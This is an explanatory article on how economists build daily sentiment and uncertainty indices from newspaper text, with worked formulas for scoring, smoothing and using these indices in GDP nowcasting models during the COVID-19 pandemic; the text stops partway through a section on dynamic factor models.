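# News-based text indices for forecasting economic activity, and how they performed in the COVID-19 pandemic

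## What is a news-based index, and why did the pandemic create demand for one?

A news-based index is a time series, usually daily, that economists compute from the text of news articles to track all or part of the economy. Some indices record how often articles mention certain words. Others record news sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the wording of economic news is. Because newspapers come out every day, these indices can be updated sooner than official statistics. Economists had worked on such measures since the 2000s, and demand for them rose in the spring of 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic shut economies down faster than statisticians could measure the damage.

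Britain's official figures took weeks to appear. Restrictions on movement began on 23 March 2020, so April was the first full month of lockdown, but the Office for National Statistics (ONS) did not publish its first estimate of April's services output until 12 June. The ONS's *Index of Services, UK* (2020) recorded a fall of 19.0% in one month, and in a companion release the ONS (2020) estimated that the whole economy had shrunk by 20.4% in April and was about 25% smaller than in February. By then, ministers and central bankers had been making emergency policy for eleven weeks without an official measure of the economy's total output in April. A month after the April release, the ONS also revised its estimate of the fall in total output in March from 5.8% to 6.9%, mostly because of new information on health and education.

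### What economists know, and on which day

The ONS's page for its *GDP monthly estimate, UK* (2020) defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the value of the goods and services a country produces. GDP growth is the percentage change in that value from one period to the next, adjusted for inflation. American statisticians quote quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is the change if that quarter's pace continued for a year. A fall of 4.8% at an annual rate is a fall of about 1.2% from the previous quarter, a difference that is easy to miss when comparing countries.

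Economists sort the other available figures into hard and soft data. Hard data are official measurements of activity, such as output, sales and employment. Soft data are opinions and expectations, mostly from surveys of households and firms. The best-known American example is the consumer sentiment index. The University of Michigan's *Coronavirus recession* explains that interviewers for the index telephone a national sample of households throughout the month. Soft data usually arrive first. *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) lists the delay for each major American series as of January 2011. The Conference Board's consumer confidence index came out five days before the end of the month it covered. Payroll employment came out seven days after the month ended, retail sales and industrial production 14 days after, consumer spending 29 days after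 and foreign trade 43 days after. The first GDP estimate took about a month in the United States and two to three weeks longer in the euro area.

Because of these delays, the latest GDP figure available to an economist in Washington on Friday 20 March 2020 described the last quarter of 2019, when the economy grew by 2.1%. The latest retail sales and industrial production figures covered February. New claims for unemployment benefit, which the government counts every week, stood at 281,000 for the week to 14 March, up from about 210,000 but not at a catastrophic level. The newest consumer survey used interviews from 26 February to 11 March, and its result slightly beat economists' expectations, according to Bloomberg News' *U.S. consumer sentiment falls less than forecast in March* (2020).

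Six days later, the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020) showed 3.28 million new claims in a single week, against a previous record of 695,000 in October 1982. The next day Ausick (2020), in *US Consumer Sentiment Plunged in March on COVID-19 Fears*, reported that the final March reading of consumer sentiment was well below the preliminary one. The monthly jobs report followed on 3 April, but Beach (2020), who headed the Bureau of Labor Statistics, noted in the *Commissioner's Statement on the Employment Situation News Release* that its surveys covered the week or pay period that included 12 March, before many businesses and schools had closed. Beach added that the unemployment rate would have been almost a percentage point higher if interviewers had not misclassified some absent workers.

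The March figures for retail sales and industrial production came out on 15 April 2020. Retail sales fell 8.7%, according to Census Bureau data reported in *Retail Sales decreased 8.7% in March* (Calculated Risk, 2020). In *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2020), the Federal Reserve used data on stay-at-home orders to estimate production late in the month. Two weeks later, the Bureau of Economic Analysis published *Gross Domestic Product, 1st Quarter 2020 (Advance Estimate)* (2020), based on source data it described as incomplete. Its second estimate, a month later, showed a slightly larger fall in GDP (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2020).

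| Date in 2020 | New figure | Period it describes | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Consumer sentiment, preliminary: 95.9, from 101.0 in February | 26 February to 11 March | Soft | Bloomberg News |
| 26 March | New unemployment claims: 3.28 million | Week to 21 March | Hard | Department of Labor |
| 27 March | Consumer sentiment, final: 89.1 | March | Soft | Ausick |
| 3 April | Payroll employment: down 701,000 | Pay period including 12 March | Hard | Beach |
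| 15 April | Retail sales: down 8.7% | March | Hard | Calculated Risk |
| 15 April | Industrial production: down 5.4% | March | Hard | Federal Reserve |
| 29 April | GDP, first estimate: down 4.8% at an annual rate | January to March | Hard | Bureau of Economic Analysis |
| 28 May | GDP, second estimate: down 5.0% at an annual rate | January to March | Hard | Bureau of Economic Analysis |

The committee that dates American recessions took even longer. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) placed the peak of the expansion in February.

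The name for an estimate depends on when it is made and which period it covers. An estimate of first-quarter GDP growth made on 20 March was a nowcast, which is an estimate of the current quarter before the official figure exists. On 15 April the quarter was over but the government had not yet published its figure, so an estimate of the same number was a backcast. An estimate of third-quarter GDP made on either date was a forecast. *Deep Dynamic Factor Models* (2020) separates nowcasts from backcasts in this way, but *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a just-completed period as part of the nowcast.

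### The gap that text might fill

Central banks had statistical models for nowcasting well before 2020. These models combine many data series as they are released and revise the estimate when a release differs from the model's forecast. Bańbura and colleagues reviewed the literature up to 2013 and concluded that GDP forecasts clearly beat the naive assumption of constant growth only for the current and previous quarters. They also found soft data extremely important early in a quarter, when no hard data for that quarter exist.

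A daily index looks most useful in that early stretch, but being daily does not guarantee that it will help. Share prices, interest rates and the oil price are also available every day, and when Bańbura and colleagues added them to a model of American GDP, the nowcast became no more precise. A news-based index also has to improve on existing models, which are already good. Official figures are still slow to arrive. Zhao and colleagues describe delays of weeks to months, and *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025), a study of euro area countries, reports that some monthly series come as much as three months late, while news data come with no delay.

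Newspaper text was one of several fast sources that economists tried in 2020. *Using machine learning and big data to analyse the business cycle*, a European Central Bank article by Hirschbühl, Onorante and Saiz (2021), lists electricity use, card payments, job postings, air quality and mobility statistics among those that gave a picture of the economy weeks before surveys and hard data. Most of these have a direct physical or financial link to activity, which text lacks, but their histories are short. Forecasters need past recessions to learn how a series behaves in one, and many of the new series covered none. Newspaper archives go back decades, so when Buckman, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) introduced the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's daily index on 6 April in *News Sentiment in the Time of COVID-19*, they could start it in 1980 and compare the pandemic with earlier downturns.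 Text is also cheap because a computer can score it, whereas a survey needs interviewers. However, Hirschbühl and colleagues point out that no statistical office checks data from these fast sources, that the data were not collected for economic analysis, and that they are often very noisy.

### Why articles might carry information about the economy

Journalists often report an event before statisticians count it. If a car plant closes on a Tuesday, the paper can report it on Wednesday, but the lost output enters the industrial production index around the middle of the following month, and GDP later than that. Reporters also cover things that no monthly series records well, such as how worried employers are or what a new regulation might do. But news coverage is not a statistical sample, and an editor may well prefer a story about the closure to one about the reopening. Newspapers also write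 about official releases and the stock market, so part of any index repeats what a nowcasting model already contains, and only the rest is useful to a forecaster.

News may also change what people spend. If enough families put off buying a car after reading about layoffs, car sales fall. The evidence for this effect is indirect. Buckman and colleagues cite a study of American states by Benhabib and Spiegel, who found that a drop of one standard deviation in the Michigan consumer survey is associated with a 2.3% drop in personal consumption. The survey records what households told interviewers, so this result doesn't show that newspaper wording affects their mood. Hirschbühl and colleagues offer more direct evidence, using an index of policy uncertainty that an algorithm built from newspapers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In their estimates for 2000 to 2019, a rise in uncertainty lowers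 private consumption and lowers business investment by more. These estimates depend on an assumption about the order in which the variables affect one another. They found no significant effect for uncertainty about trade policy alone.

If news articles only report facts early, an index loses its value for a given quarter once the official numbers are in, but if articles also affect spending, the index might help forecast later quarters as well. The spring of 2020 is a poor time to look for an effect on spending, because governments had closed restaurants. Buckman and colleagues noted that social distancing rules were holding down spending directly, whatever people felt.

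### From stock returns to central banks

The early work was about financial markets. Paul Tetlock (2007) scored newspaper articles with a dictionary, a fixed list of words with positive or negative scores, and found that the result predicted excess stock returns one day ahead but not more than a week ahead. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald (2011) then showed that the choice of words matters. A general word list counts "liability", "tax" and "cost" as negative, but these words are routine in financial writing. Loughran and McDonald's own list for finance gave better forecasts of returns.

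Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis (2016) applied the idea to the wider economy with their Economic Policy Uncertainty index, probably the best-known news-based index. It is the share of newspaper articles that contain a required combination of words about the economy, policy and uncertainty. This is a Boolean count, so it doesn't require scoring the articles' sentiment. No official agency measures uncertainty about policy, so the index provided a new statistic rather than a faster version of an existing one. Baker, Bloom and Davis found that investment and employment fall after the index rises.

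Central banks took an interest from the mid-2010s. In 2017, Adam Shapiro and Daniel Wilson of the San Francisco Fed presented a news-based indicator that led to the index the bank released during the pandemic. In 2018, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England gave a speech on what new forms of big data could offer economists. That same year, Leif Anders Thorsrud built a daily measure of the Norwegian economy from the country's leading business newspaper. He used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each article belongs to each group. He then gave each topic its own sentiment series. The resulting nowcasts could compete with those from the Norwegian central bank's best statistical models. By 2021, Hirschbühl and colleagues could cite news-based work on Italy, Spain and Belgium, as well as the European Central Bank's own daily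 indicators. They judged that the pandemic had sped up an existing trend.

### The Economics Observatory's judgement in 2020

In mid-2020, *Can textual analysis be used to track the economy during the pandemic?* reviewed this research for the Economics Observatory, a British website that answers public questions about the economy. Craig Thamotheram of the National Institute of Economic and Social Research wrote the review before the April services figure was out and last updated it on 14 July. Thamotheram concluded that text could improve nowcasts and forecasts, but that the research was young and economists still had to validate the findings "across media sources, countries and methods". The review also repeated a call by Algaba and colleagues, in their survey of the field, for more effort to make sentiment measures reproducible.

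The studies that Thamotheram cites support the caution. Thorsrud used one Norwegian newspaper. Marc Burri and Daniel Kaufmann (2020) combined news sentiment with financial market data to track the Swiss economy with a one-day delay. They reported a high correlation with other Swiss indicators, which is weaker evidence than a better forecast. Two teams worked on British newspapers. Dooruj Rambaccussing and Andrzej Kwiatkowski labelled 1,600 articles by hand and trained a model on them to classify another 393,000. The scores helped to forecast output and unemployment but not inflation. Eleni Kalamara and colleagues instead counted about 8,800 economic terms and used the counts in a machine-learning method, which beat competing models on several variables, including during the 2008–09 financial crisis. These results are encouraging, but each study used the press of a single country, so they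 don't show whether the methods would have worked elsewhere.

Thamotheram's review also includes a cautionary result about Google search data. Early studies had found that the data improved forecasts of retail sales, unemployment and tourism. When Niesert and colleagues (2019) repeated the tests using only data that a forecaster would have had at the time, the search data improved forecasts only for unemployment. Nobody had yet tested news-based indices in this way on the pandemic's worst months. The Bureau of Economic Analysis had scheduled its first estimate of US GDP for the second quarter, which included April, for 30 July, sixteen days after Thamotheram's last update.

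## How is newspaper text turned into a daily index?

Most economists who build a daily index from newspapers follow the same sequence. They choose newspapers and articles, remove duplicates, clean the text, score each article, correct for the mix of newspapers, average the scores by day, smooth the averages and rescale the result. *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and finds that teams differ most in how they score text and average the scores. The San Francisco Fed's index is a good example to follow from start to finish, because the bank posts its code and *Measuring News Sentiment* (Shapiro, Sudhof and Wilson, 2020) explains the reasons for most of the choices behind it.

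### Choosing newspapers and articles

Shapiro and colleagues bought an archive of 16 major American newspapers from LexisNexis, a news database that tags each article with topics and countries and rates how relevant each tag is. They took articles and editorials from January 1980 to April 2015 that LexisNexis rated at least 85% relevant to both the United States and the economy. They dropped anything under 200 words, because a score based on few words is noisy. They also required at least one of the words "said", "says", "told", "stated", "wrote" and "reported", arguing that articles quoting people carry more emotion. This left 238,685 articles, or only about 18 a day across all 16 papers.

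The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco now gets the articles from 24 newspapers through a different database, Factiva, and updates the data weekly, according to its *Daily News Sentiment Index* page (updated August 2026). Factiva may classify economics articles differently from LexisNexis, so the switch could move the index a little even if news coverage stayed the same.

Other teams chose their text differently, often for practical reasons. The monthly Economic Policy Uncertainty index uses ten leading American newspapers. The daily version in Baker, Bloom and Davis (2015), *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, needed far more articles, so it uses Newsbank, an archive of about 1,500 newspapers. Burri and Kaufmann (2020), in *A daily fever curve for the Swiss economy*, used only the headlines and opening lines of articles in three Swiss newspapers, because these are free to read online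 and often contain the main message. The Banco de España's *EPU indices for Spain based on boolean searches* come in three versions, based on Spanish newspapers, the foreign English-language press, or both. It isn't obvious which a forecaster should prefer, because Spanish newspapers cover far more of the economy but foreign ones may be less influenced by Spanish party politics.

### Removing duplicates and cleaning the text

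A story that enters the archive twice counts twice. Shapiro and colleagues dealt with this by dropping everything that LexisNexis labels a brief, a summary or a digest, since these mostly repeat articles that appear elsewhere. The rule doesn't catch a news agency report that several papers print, but perhaps those copies should count. Although they add no new facts, a story that several editors chose to run may well be more important than one chosen by a single editor.

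Cleaning usually means splitting the text into words, reducing each word to its base form (so that "improves" and "improved" count as the same word) and deleting very common words such as "the" and "of". Mavillonio and colleagues describe these steps as fairly standard across the literature, but the steps can affect the results. Many ready-made lists of common words include "not", and a program that deletes "not" before scoring will score "not good" the same as "good". Deleting words also shortens the text, which moves any score divided by the number of words further from zero.

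### Counting articles

The simplest way to score an article is yes or no. Baker and colleagues count an article if it contains at least one term from each of three groups:

- economy: "economic" or "economy"
- uncertainty: "uncertain" or "uncertainty"
- policy: "congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House", with variants such as "regulatory" and "the Fed"

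For each newspaper and month they then calculate a share:

share = articles with all three kinds of term ÷ all articles in that newspaper that month

They divide each newspaper's series by its own standard deviation over 1985 to 2010, so that a paper whose share swings widely doesn't dominate. Then they average the ten papers and multiply by a constant that makes the index average 100 over 1985 to 2009:

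index = constant × average over newspapers of (share ÷ that newspaper's standard deviation)

A reading of 150 therefore means that such articles were roughly half as common again as in a typical month of those years.

An article reporting that uncertainty over taxes has ended counts the same as one reporting that it is growing. The method also depends on journalists using the expected words. Baker and colleagues found more than 8,000 articles in Newsbank about the partial federal government shutdowns between November 1995 and January 1996. Fewer than 25% mentioned the economy, fewer than 2% mentioned uncertainty and only 1% mentioned both, so the index shows no large spike. They conclude that political turmoil doesn't always raise uncertainty about economic policy. That is plausible, though a journalist can describe an uncertain situation without using the word.

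A paper's share of qualifying articles also depends on how many articles it prints in total. If a paper prints 3,000 articles in a month and 30 qualify, the share is 1%. If it then closes its sports desk and prints 2,500 articles, 30 qualifying articles make up 1.2%, and its contribution to the index rises by a fifth with no change in its economic coverage.

A Boolean count can also measure direction. The Bank of Spain's daily indicator, which Aguilar, Ghirelli and colleagues (2021), in *Can news help measure economic sentiment?*, designed to be updated in real time, runs two searches in place of one. Their presentation *Un nuevo indicador de sentimiento basado en noticias de periódicos* (2021) gives the details. The articles come from seven Spanish newspapers, starting in 1997, and Factiva must have classed them as economic, financial or corporate news about Spain. One search looks for upswing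 words, such as the Spanish for recovery, growth and improvement. The other looks for downswing words, such as those for recession, crisis and slowdown. Words that only show direction, such as "grow" or "fall", must stand within five words of "economic" or "economy". The score is:

score = (upswing articles − downswing articles) ÷ all economic articles

If a paper runs 400 economic articles in a month, of which 60 match the upswing search and 100 match the downswing search, its score is (60 − 100) / 400 = −0.10. An article that matches both searches adds one to each count, so it doesn't change the difference between them. The denominator includes only economic articles, so the amount of sports coverage doesn't affect the score.

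### Scoring words

The dictionary score uses every word of the article that appears on a list. Burri and Kaufmann give it as:

score = (positive words − negative words) ÷ all words

This is the same as giving each positive word +1, each negative word −1 and every other word 0, and taking the average. For example, most readers would call the invented sentence "Exports were strong and profits improved last month" good news. If the dictionary lists "strong" and "improved" as positive, two of the eight words are positive and the score is +0.25. Most readers would also call "Fears of a severe recession eased last month" good news, but if the dictionary lists "fears", "severe" and "recession" as negative and doesn't list "eased", the score is −3/8, or about −0.38.

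Negation is easier to handle than context. Shapiro and colleagues reverse the sign of a word if a term such as "not" appears among the three words before it. In "Exports were not strong, but profits improved last month", the rule makes "strong" negative but leaves "improved" positive, because "not" is four words away. The sentence scores zero, which seems fair for mixed news. The rule doesn't help with the sentence about recession fears, because scoring that sentence correctly requires treating fewer fears as good news.

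The same problem occurs in real articles. In December 1991 the *San Francisco Chronicle* ran "Big Savings On Mortgages", an article that welcomed a fall in mortgage rates. Shapiro and colleagues report that a human reader gave it 5 out of 5, the top mark. All four dictionaries they show for it scored it negative, including the one they finally adopted (−0.08), because words such as "drop" counted against it. The adopted dictionary gave only +0.06 to a *Washington Post* story about share prices reaching record highs. Mavillonio and colleagues point to a similar problem with "lower inflation", which is usually good news, and "lower growth", which is bad. Language models process the whole sentence and can often tell the two apart.

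Averaging over many articles would cancel most of these mistakes if they were random, but they can happen together. When interest rates fall, many articles report a drop or a cut in the same week, and a dictionary that scores one of them wrongly will score most of them wrongly in the same direction.

### Which words go in the dictionary

Shapiro and colleagues started from three existing dictionaries: the Harvard General Inquirer, which covers general English (3,626 scored words), Loughran and McDonald's, which comes from companies' annual reports (2,707), and Hu and Liu's, which comes from online movie reviews (6,786). Together they score only 9.1% of the words in the newspaper articles. Loughran and McDonald's alone scores 2.8%, or five or six words in a 200-word article, which is why very short articles are a problem.

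To score more words, they built a dictionary from the news articles themselves. They first sorted every sentence in the archive into positive, neutral or negative using Vader, an open-source scoring program designed for social media, to which they added the Loughran–McDonald and Hu–Liu words. Then they counted how often each word appeared in each kind of sentence. A word's score compares how strongly it is associated with positive and with negative sentences:

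word score = log [ p(word, positive) ÷ (p(word) × p(positive)) ] − log [ p(word, negative) ÷ (p(word) × p(negative)) ]

Here p(word) is the word's share of all words, p(positive) is the share of sentences that are positive, and p(word, positive) is the probability that the two occur together. The term p(word) cancels out, leaving the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in positive sentences to its frequency in negative ones. A word equally common in both scores zero, while one three times as common in positive sentences scores log 3. Finally, they rescaled all the scores to lie between −1 and 1.

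This method scores every word in the archive, but it builds the new dictionary from sentences that the older word lists have classified. If Vader misclassifies a sentence about falling mortgage rates, the error affects the scores of the other words in that sentence. The final version uses the Loughran–McDonald score where there is one, then Hu and Liu's, and takes only the remaining words from the new dictionary. It covers 50,754 words. Compared with human ratings of 800 articles, it performed best of all the versions tested, although its lead over the two older dictionaries with the negation rule was not statistically significant.

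### Other languages

English dictionaries cannot score articles from newspapers such as *Handelsblatt* or *Le Monde* in their original languages. Ashwin, Kalamara and Saiz translated all their euro area articles into English, which let them apply the same well-tested dictionary to every country. In a later European Central Bank working paper, *What can newspaper articles reveal about the euro area economy?* (2025), Saiz and Medina Magro scored German, French, Italian and Spanish articles without translating them.

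According to a policy brief on the same work by Medina Magro and Saiz, economists who are native speakers helped to write a short dictionary for each language. The program finds sentences with a topic word, such as one beginning with "econom", and looks for a direction word within five words on either side. "Improve" marks an increase and "slow" a decrease. An article counts as positive if it has more increase sentences than decrease sentences, and negative if it has fewer. The daily score is the number of positive articles minus the number of negative ones, divided by the number of all relevant articles that mention the country. An article with five increase sentences and four decrease sentences therefore counts as much as one with nine increase sentences and no decrease sentences.

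They calculate separate indices for the economy, jobs and inflation. "Lower inflation" and "lower growth" therefore lower different indices, and nobody has to decide whether a fall in inflation is good. The rule can still misclassify sentences. As they describe it, it would count "The economy is unlikely to slow" as a decrease, because the decrease word "slow" is close to the topic word "economy".

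Leaving out translation saves money and computing time, and it avoids sending publishers' text to an outside company. Medina Magro and Saiz also report that their indices gave better nowcasts than the ones Ashwin and colleagues built from translated articles. The indices also differ in their scoring rules, however, so the better result doesn't prove that translation was the problem. The drawback of the new approach is that each country's index depends on a short word list, and a list that works well in German may work less well in Italian.

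### Correcting for the mix of newspapers

Some newspapers are gloomier than others, and editorials differ in tone from news reports, so the average tone changes when the mix of articles changes. Suppose paper A usually scores 0.03 and paper B 0.01. On Monday each runs ten articles in its usual tone, and the average is 0.02. On Tuesday A runs two and B runs 18, and the index falls 40%, to 0.012, even though neither paper changed its tone.

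Shapiro and colleagues remove this effect with a regression:

article score = day effect + newspaper-and-type effect + error

The newspaper-and-type effect captures the usual tone of a category such as *Boston Globe* editorials. The day effect is the tone that a day's articles have in common after that adjustment. The series of day effects is the raw daily index. In the example above, the day effects for Monday and Tuesday would be the same. The original paper focuses on a monthly version, which uses month effects instead of day effects.

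The regression assumes that each newspaper's usual tone stays the same for decades. *Stable sentiment and persistent dynamics in US economic news over 45 years* (Rocha, 2026) lists changes that the regression does not correct for, including changes in the number of articles, the topics newspapers cover, journalistic style and the meaning of words. A newspaper that grew steadily gloomier from 1990 onwards would pull the index down, and the method could not distinguish this from a worsening economy.

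Baker and colleagues, like Aguilar and colleagues, handle the mix of newspapers by calculating a separate series for each one, scaling it, and averaging the results with equal weights. The San Francisco regression gives every article the same weight, so a newspaper that prints more economics has more influence. The mix is harder to handle in the daily Economic Policy Uncertainty index, because newspapers enter and leave Newsbank and their number has grown greatly over time. The daily index's monthly averages have a correlation of 0.85 with the ten-newspaper index, but Baker and colleagues prefer the ten-newspaper index for studying long periods.

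### Smoothing: noise against delay

With so few articles a day, the raw daily index fluctuates a lot. Rocha obtained the unsmoothed San Francisco series, which runs to October 2025, and found a correlation of only about 0.35 between one day's value and the next, so yesterday's value accounts for about 12% of the variation in today's. The series also has a weekly pattern, which Rocha attributes to newspapers' production schedules.

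For the published index, Buckman and colleagues average all past days, giving each article 5% less weight with every day that passes. They compare this with the way economists measure a country's stock of machinery, where older investments count for less because they have depreciated. The same rule fits in one line:

today's index = 0.05 × today's raw score + 0.95 × yesterday's index

After d days a news item has 0.95ᵈ of its original weight. This reaches one half when d = log 0.5 ÷ log 0.95, or about 13.5 days. If the tone of the news drops one day and stays at the new level, the index has made 1 − 0.95ⁿ of the full drop after n days, which is 40% after 10 days and 79% after 30. The index keeps falling for weeks after the news has stopped getting worse. A shock that lasts one day moves the index by a twentieth of the shock's size.

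The benefit is less noise. If the random errors on different days are unrelated, this average cuts their standard deviation to about 16% of its original size. Other rules strike the balance differently:

| Smoothing rule | Share of a sudden change visible after 10 days | After 30 days | Random noise that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the last 7 days | 100% | 100% | 38% |
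| Weights fall 10% a day | 65% | 96% | 23% |
| Weights fall 5% a day | 40% | 79% | 16% |
| Average of the last 90 days | 11% | 33% | 11% |

The noise figures are optimistic, because a big story often runs for several days and so do the errors in scoring it. Aguilar and colleagues plot their Spanish indicator as a seven-day average, which also removes the weekly pattern because every window contains each day of the week once. Medina Magro and Saiz plot their euro area indices as 90-day averages, which suits a comparison with quarterly GDP but would make it hard to detect a recession in its second week.

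The choice of depreciation rate matters a good deal in the first ten days of a crisis, as the gap between 40% and 65% shows. Buckman and colleagues say that their results are "not particularly sensitive to the exact depreciation rate", which may be true when comparing months or years. The weekly update can add several more days of delay. A forecaster who wants a faster signal can undo the smoothing, because today's raw score equals 20 times today's index minus 19 times yesterday's. This magnifies any rounding in the published figures and brings back all the noise.

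Some evidence favours averaging over weeks. Shapiro and colleagues used the news since the last consumer survey to predict the next one, adding one day of articles at a time. The estimated effect of the news generally grew and became more statistically significant as they added days, up to 14 for the Michigan survey and 28 for the Conference Board's. They suggest that each extra day adds information and that averaging also reduces noise. Rocha's results make a single fixed rate harder to defend. Shocks fade more slowly than a constant daily percentage would imply, and swings in tone have tended to last longer since 2009, so a rate that suited the news of the 1980s may be wrong for today's.

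Burri and Kaufmann reduce noise without averaging over time, by using a statistical model to extract what their news scores have in common with bond yields and measures of stock market volatility. The errors in one series mostly don't appear in the others, so the combined measure is smoother and still up to date. But it is no longer based only on news, and it can't be used to measure what the news adds to the market data.

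### Standardising

Dictionary scores have no natural unit, so a tone of −0.02 is hard to interpret on its own. Economists usually subtract the series' average and divide by its standard deviation, which gives each value as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. Shapiro and colleagues do this when they plot their monthly index against the Michigan survey.

Standardising an index requires choosing a base period, the years treated as normal. Aguilar and colleagues use January 1997 to February 2020, and Medina Magro and Saiz also stop before the pandemic. Including the pandemic would raise the standard deviation and make every earlier downturn look smaller. For a finished index, this changes only the scale, and a forecasting regression would give the same predictions. The choice matters more when researchers standardise each newspaper's series before averaging, as Baker and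 colleagues and Aguilar and colleagues do, because it changes how much each newspaper counts and therefore the shape of the index.

The normal size of an index's movements can also change over time. In Rocha's three-year windows, the standard deviation of the raw San Francisco series fell from about 0.020 to 0.014 over the period. A drop of 0.02 was therefore ordinary in the early years but is fairly unusual now, and a single standard deviation for the whole period would not show this change.

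### Which choices are arbitrary?

Researchers based some of these choices on tests. Baker and colleagues chose their policy words with help from students who read thousands of articles, and Shapiro and colleagues compared dictionaries against human ratings. They found that more elaborate word weighting did no better than the simple score, and that adding the general English dictionary to the other two made the results slightly worse.

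Many other choices are conventions that could easily have been different. Shapiro and colleagues drop articles under 200 words, while Mavillonio and colleagues keep only those over 300. There is no economic reason to set the cut-off for relevance ratings at 85%, or the distance between "economy" and "slow" at five words. Medina Magro and Saiz give Germany, France, Italy and Spain equal weight in their euro area index, although Germany's economy is much larger than Spain's and other multi-country studies often weight by GDP. Buckman and colleagues make clear that the 5% rate is also an assumption.

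The denominator may be the least noticed of these choices. Mavillonio and colleagues used a language model to label every sentence in 143,755 financial articles from 2025. The average article had about six positive sentences, 37 neutral ones and five negative ones. Subtracting the negative count from the positive count and dividing by all the sentences gives such an article a score of 1/48, or 0.02. Dividing by only the positive and negative sentences gives 1/11, or 0.09. The two formulas also rank articles differently. An article with one positive sentence and 47 neutral ones also scores 0.02 by the first formula, but it scores 1, the highest possible, by the second.

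## How does a daily index enter a GDP nowcast, and what counts as an improvement?

A daily index has about 91 values for each quarterly GDP figure. Giving each day its own coefficient in a regression would require far more quarters of data than exist. Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas (2020), in *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions With an Application to Nowcasting*, count fewer than 300 quarters of American GDP growth since the Second World War, and the San Francisco Fed's index overlaps with fewer than 190 of them. Forecasters therefore compress the daily values into one or a few numbers before relating them to GDP growth. They also need a method that works in the middle of a quarter, when only half of the daily values are available.

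### Averaging the quarter so far

The simplest method is to average all the days of the quarter up to today. Ashwin, Kalamara and Saiz (2024), in *Nowcasting Euro area GDP with news sentiment*, did this with articles from 15 European newspapers. Macro Hive's *using newspapers to monitor growth in real time*, a research firm's summary of their work, explains that they start a new average on the first day of each quarter, so December's news has no effect on the nowcast for January to March. The average is noisy in the first weeks and gets steadier as days accumulate. In its basic form the regression is:

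GDP growth = a + b × average sentiment in the quarter so far + c × other indicators + error

If sentiment is standardised, a is the growth rate in a quarter with average sentiment, leaving the other indicators aside, and b is the change in growth associated with a one-unit increase in sentiment. The forecaster estimates both from past quarters. Ashwin and colleagues use the purchasing managers' index (PMI), a monthly survey of companies, as the other indicator.

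An invented example for the first quarter of 2020 shows what the average does to a sudden shock. Suppose daily sentiment is 0 until 11 March and −2 on each of the last 20 days. On 31 March the average is:

(71 × 0 + 20 × −2) ÷ 91 = −0.44

On 20 March the average is only −18/80, or about −0.23. To turn −0.44 into a GDP figure, suppose past quarters give a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, with growth measured in per cent on the previous quarter. The nowcast is then 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.44, or growth of about 0.15%. According to the first estimate, American GDP fell by about 1.2% in that quarter. To get that figure from an average of −0.44, b would have to be about 3.9, nearly five times the value estimated from past quarters.

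Averaging the index makes sense because GDP also adds up the whole quarter. If output drops by 10% on 12 March and stays there, the quarter's output is only 2.2% below normal because the first 71 days were normal. But the average discards the order of events. A quarter in which sentiment was −0.44 every day would produce the same nowcast, even though output has just fallen sharply in the first case and is slightly weak throughout in the second.

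The difference matters most for the following quarter. If output stays 10% below normal from April to June, second-quarter GDP is about 8% lower than in the first quarter. If sentiment is −2 every day, the nowcast is 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1%. Sentiment would have to reach about −10.6 for the nowcast to match the 8% fall, and a newspaper index can hardly go that low. A model could use a steeper slope for extreme readings, but estimating that slope requires past quarters with falls of that size.

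Averaging an index that is already smoothed makes the problem worse. Smoothing the invented series first with the San Francisco Fed's rule (a weight that falls 5% a day) changes the quarter's average from −0.44 to −0.17.

### Estimating the weight of each day

A plain average gives 2 January the same weight as 30 March. Mixed data sampling, or MIDAS, estimates the weights from the data instead. *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting* (2022) traces the method to work by Eric Ghysels and colleagues in 2004. The forecaster assumes that the weights follow a smooth curve over the days, with its shape set by two or three numbers, and finds the numbers that best fit past GDP growth. The weights can fall steadily as news gets older, or they can peak at news from several weeks ago, which would make sense if changes in the news come before changes in output. A flat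 curve gives the plain average.

Suppose the estimated weights shrink by 5% with each day of age, the rate the San Francisco Fed assumes. On 31 March 2020 the weighted average of the invented series is −1.30, about three times the plain average. The estimated weights may not be very reliable, however. In most quarters the news in January is much like the news in March, so those quarters provide little information about how to weight the months.

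*Words Matter* (2025) argues that MIDAS is useful because averaging throws away information. In simulations by Babii and colleagues, the plain average beat other simple shortcuts, such as taking only the latest value, but did clearly worse than a MIDAS regression. Real news data may behave differently.

MIDAS also keeps the number of coefficients manageable when a model has many series. In an example from Babii and colleagues, 35 monthly indicators over four quarters would need 420 separate coefficients. In their application, a curve replaces the 12 monthly coefficients of each indicator with four. They also add a penalty that shrinks coefficients towards zero and can drop a whole series if it contributes too little. With only a few monthly values per quarter, the curve may be unnecessary. *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data* (2024) uses a separate coefficient for each month of its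 monthly indicators, a variant called unrestricted MIDAS.

A MIDAS nowcast needs a new equation whenever the amount of available data changes. *Reservoir Computing for Macroeconomic Forecasting with Mixed Frequency Data* (2022) describes this as one regression for each high-frequency release within the quarter. A nowcast that uses the quarter-to-date average also needs a new equation each time, because an average over ten days is a less reliable guide than one over 90 and should have a smaller slope.

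### Summarising many series in a few factors

Many central banks nowcast GDP with a dynamic factor model. Because most economic series rise and fall together, the model splits each one into a part that it shares with the others, which a few common factors capture, and a part of its own. The factors fall if production, retail sales and business surveys all weaken in the same month, but if only car registrations fall, the model mostly treats the drop as noise.

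Van Dijk and de Winter (2023), in *Nowcasting GDP using tone-adjusted time varying news topics*, use such a model with 70 monthly series for the Netherlands. They estimate it in three steps:

1. They extract a first version of the factors from the months for which every series is available.
2. They estimate how the factors move from month to month and how GDP growth depends on them.
3. They run the Kalman filter, an algorithm that updates the factors with all the data, including the incomplete latest months.

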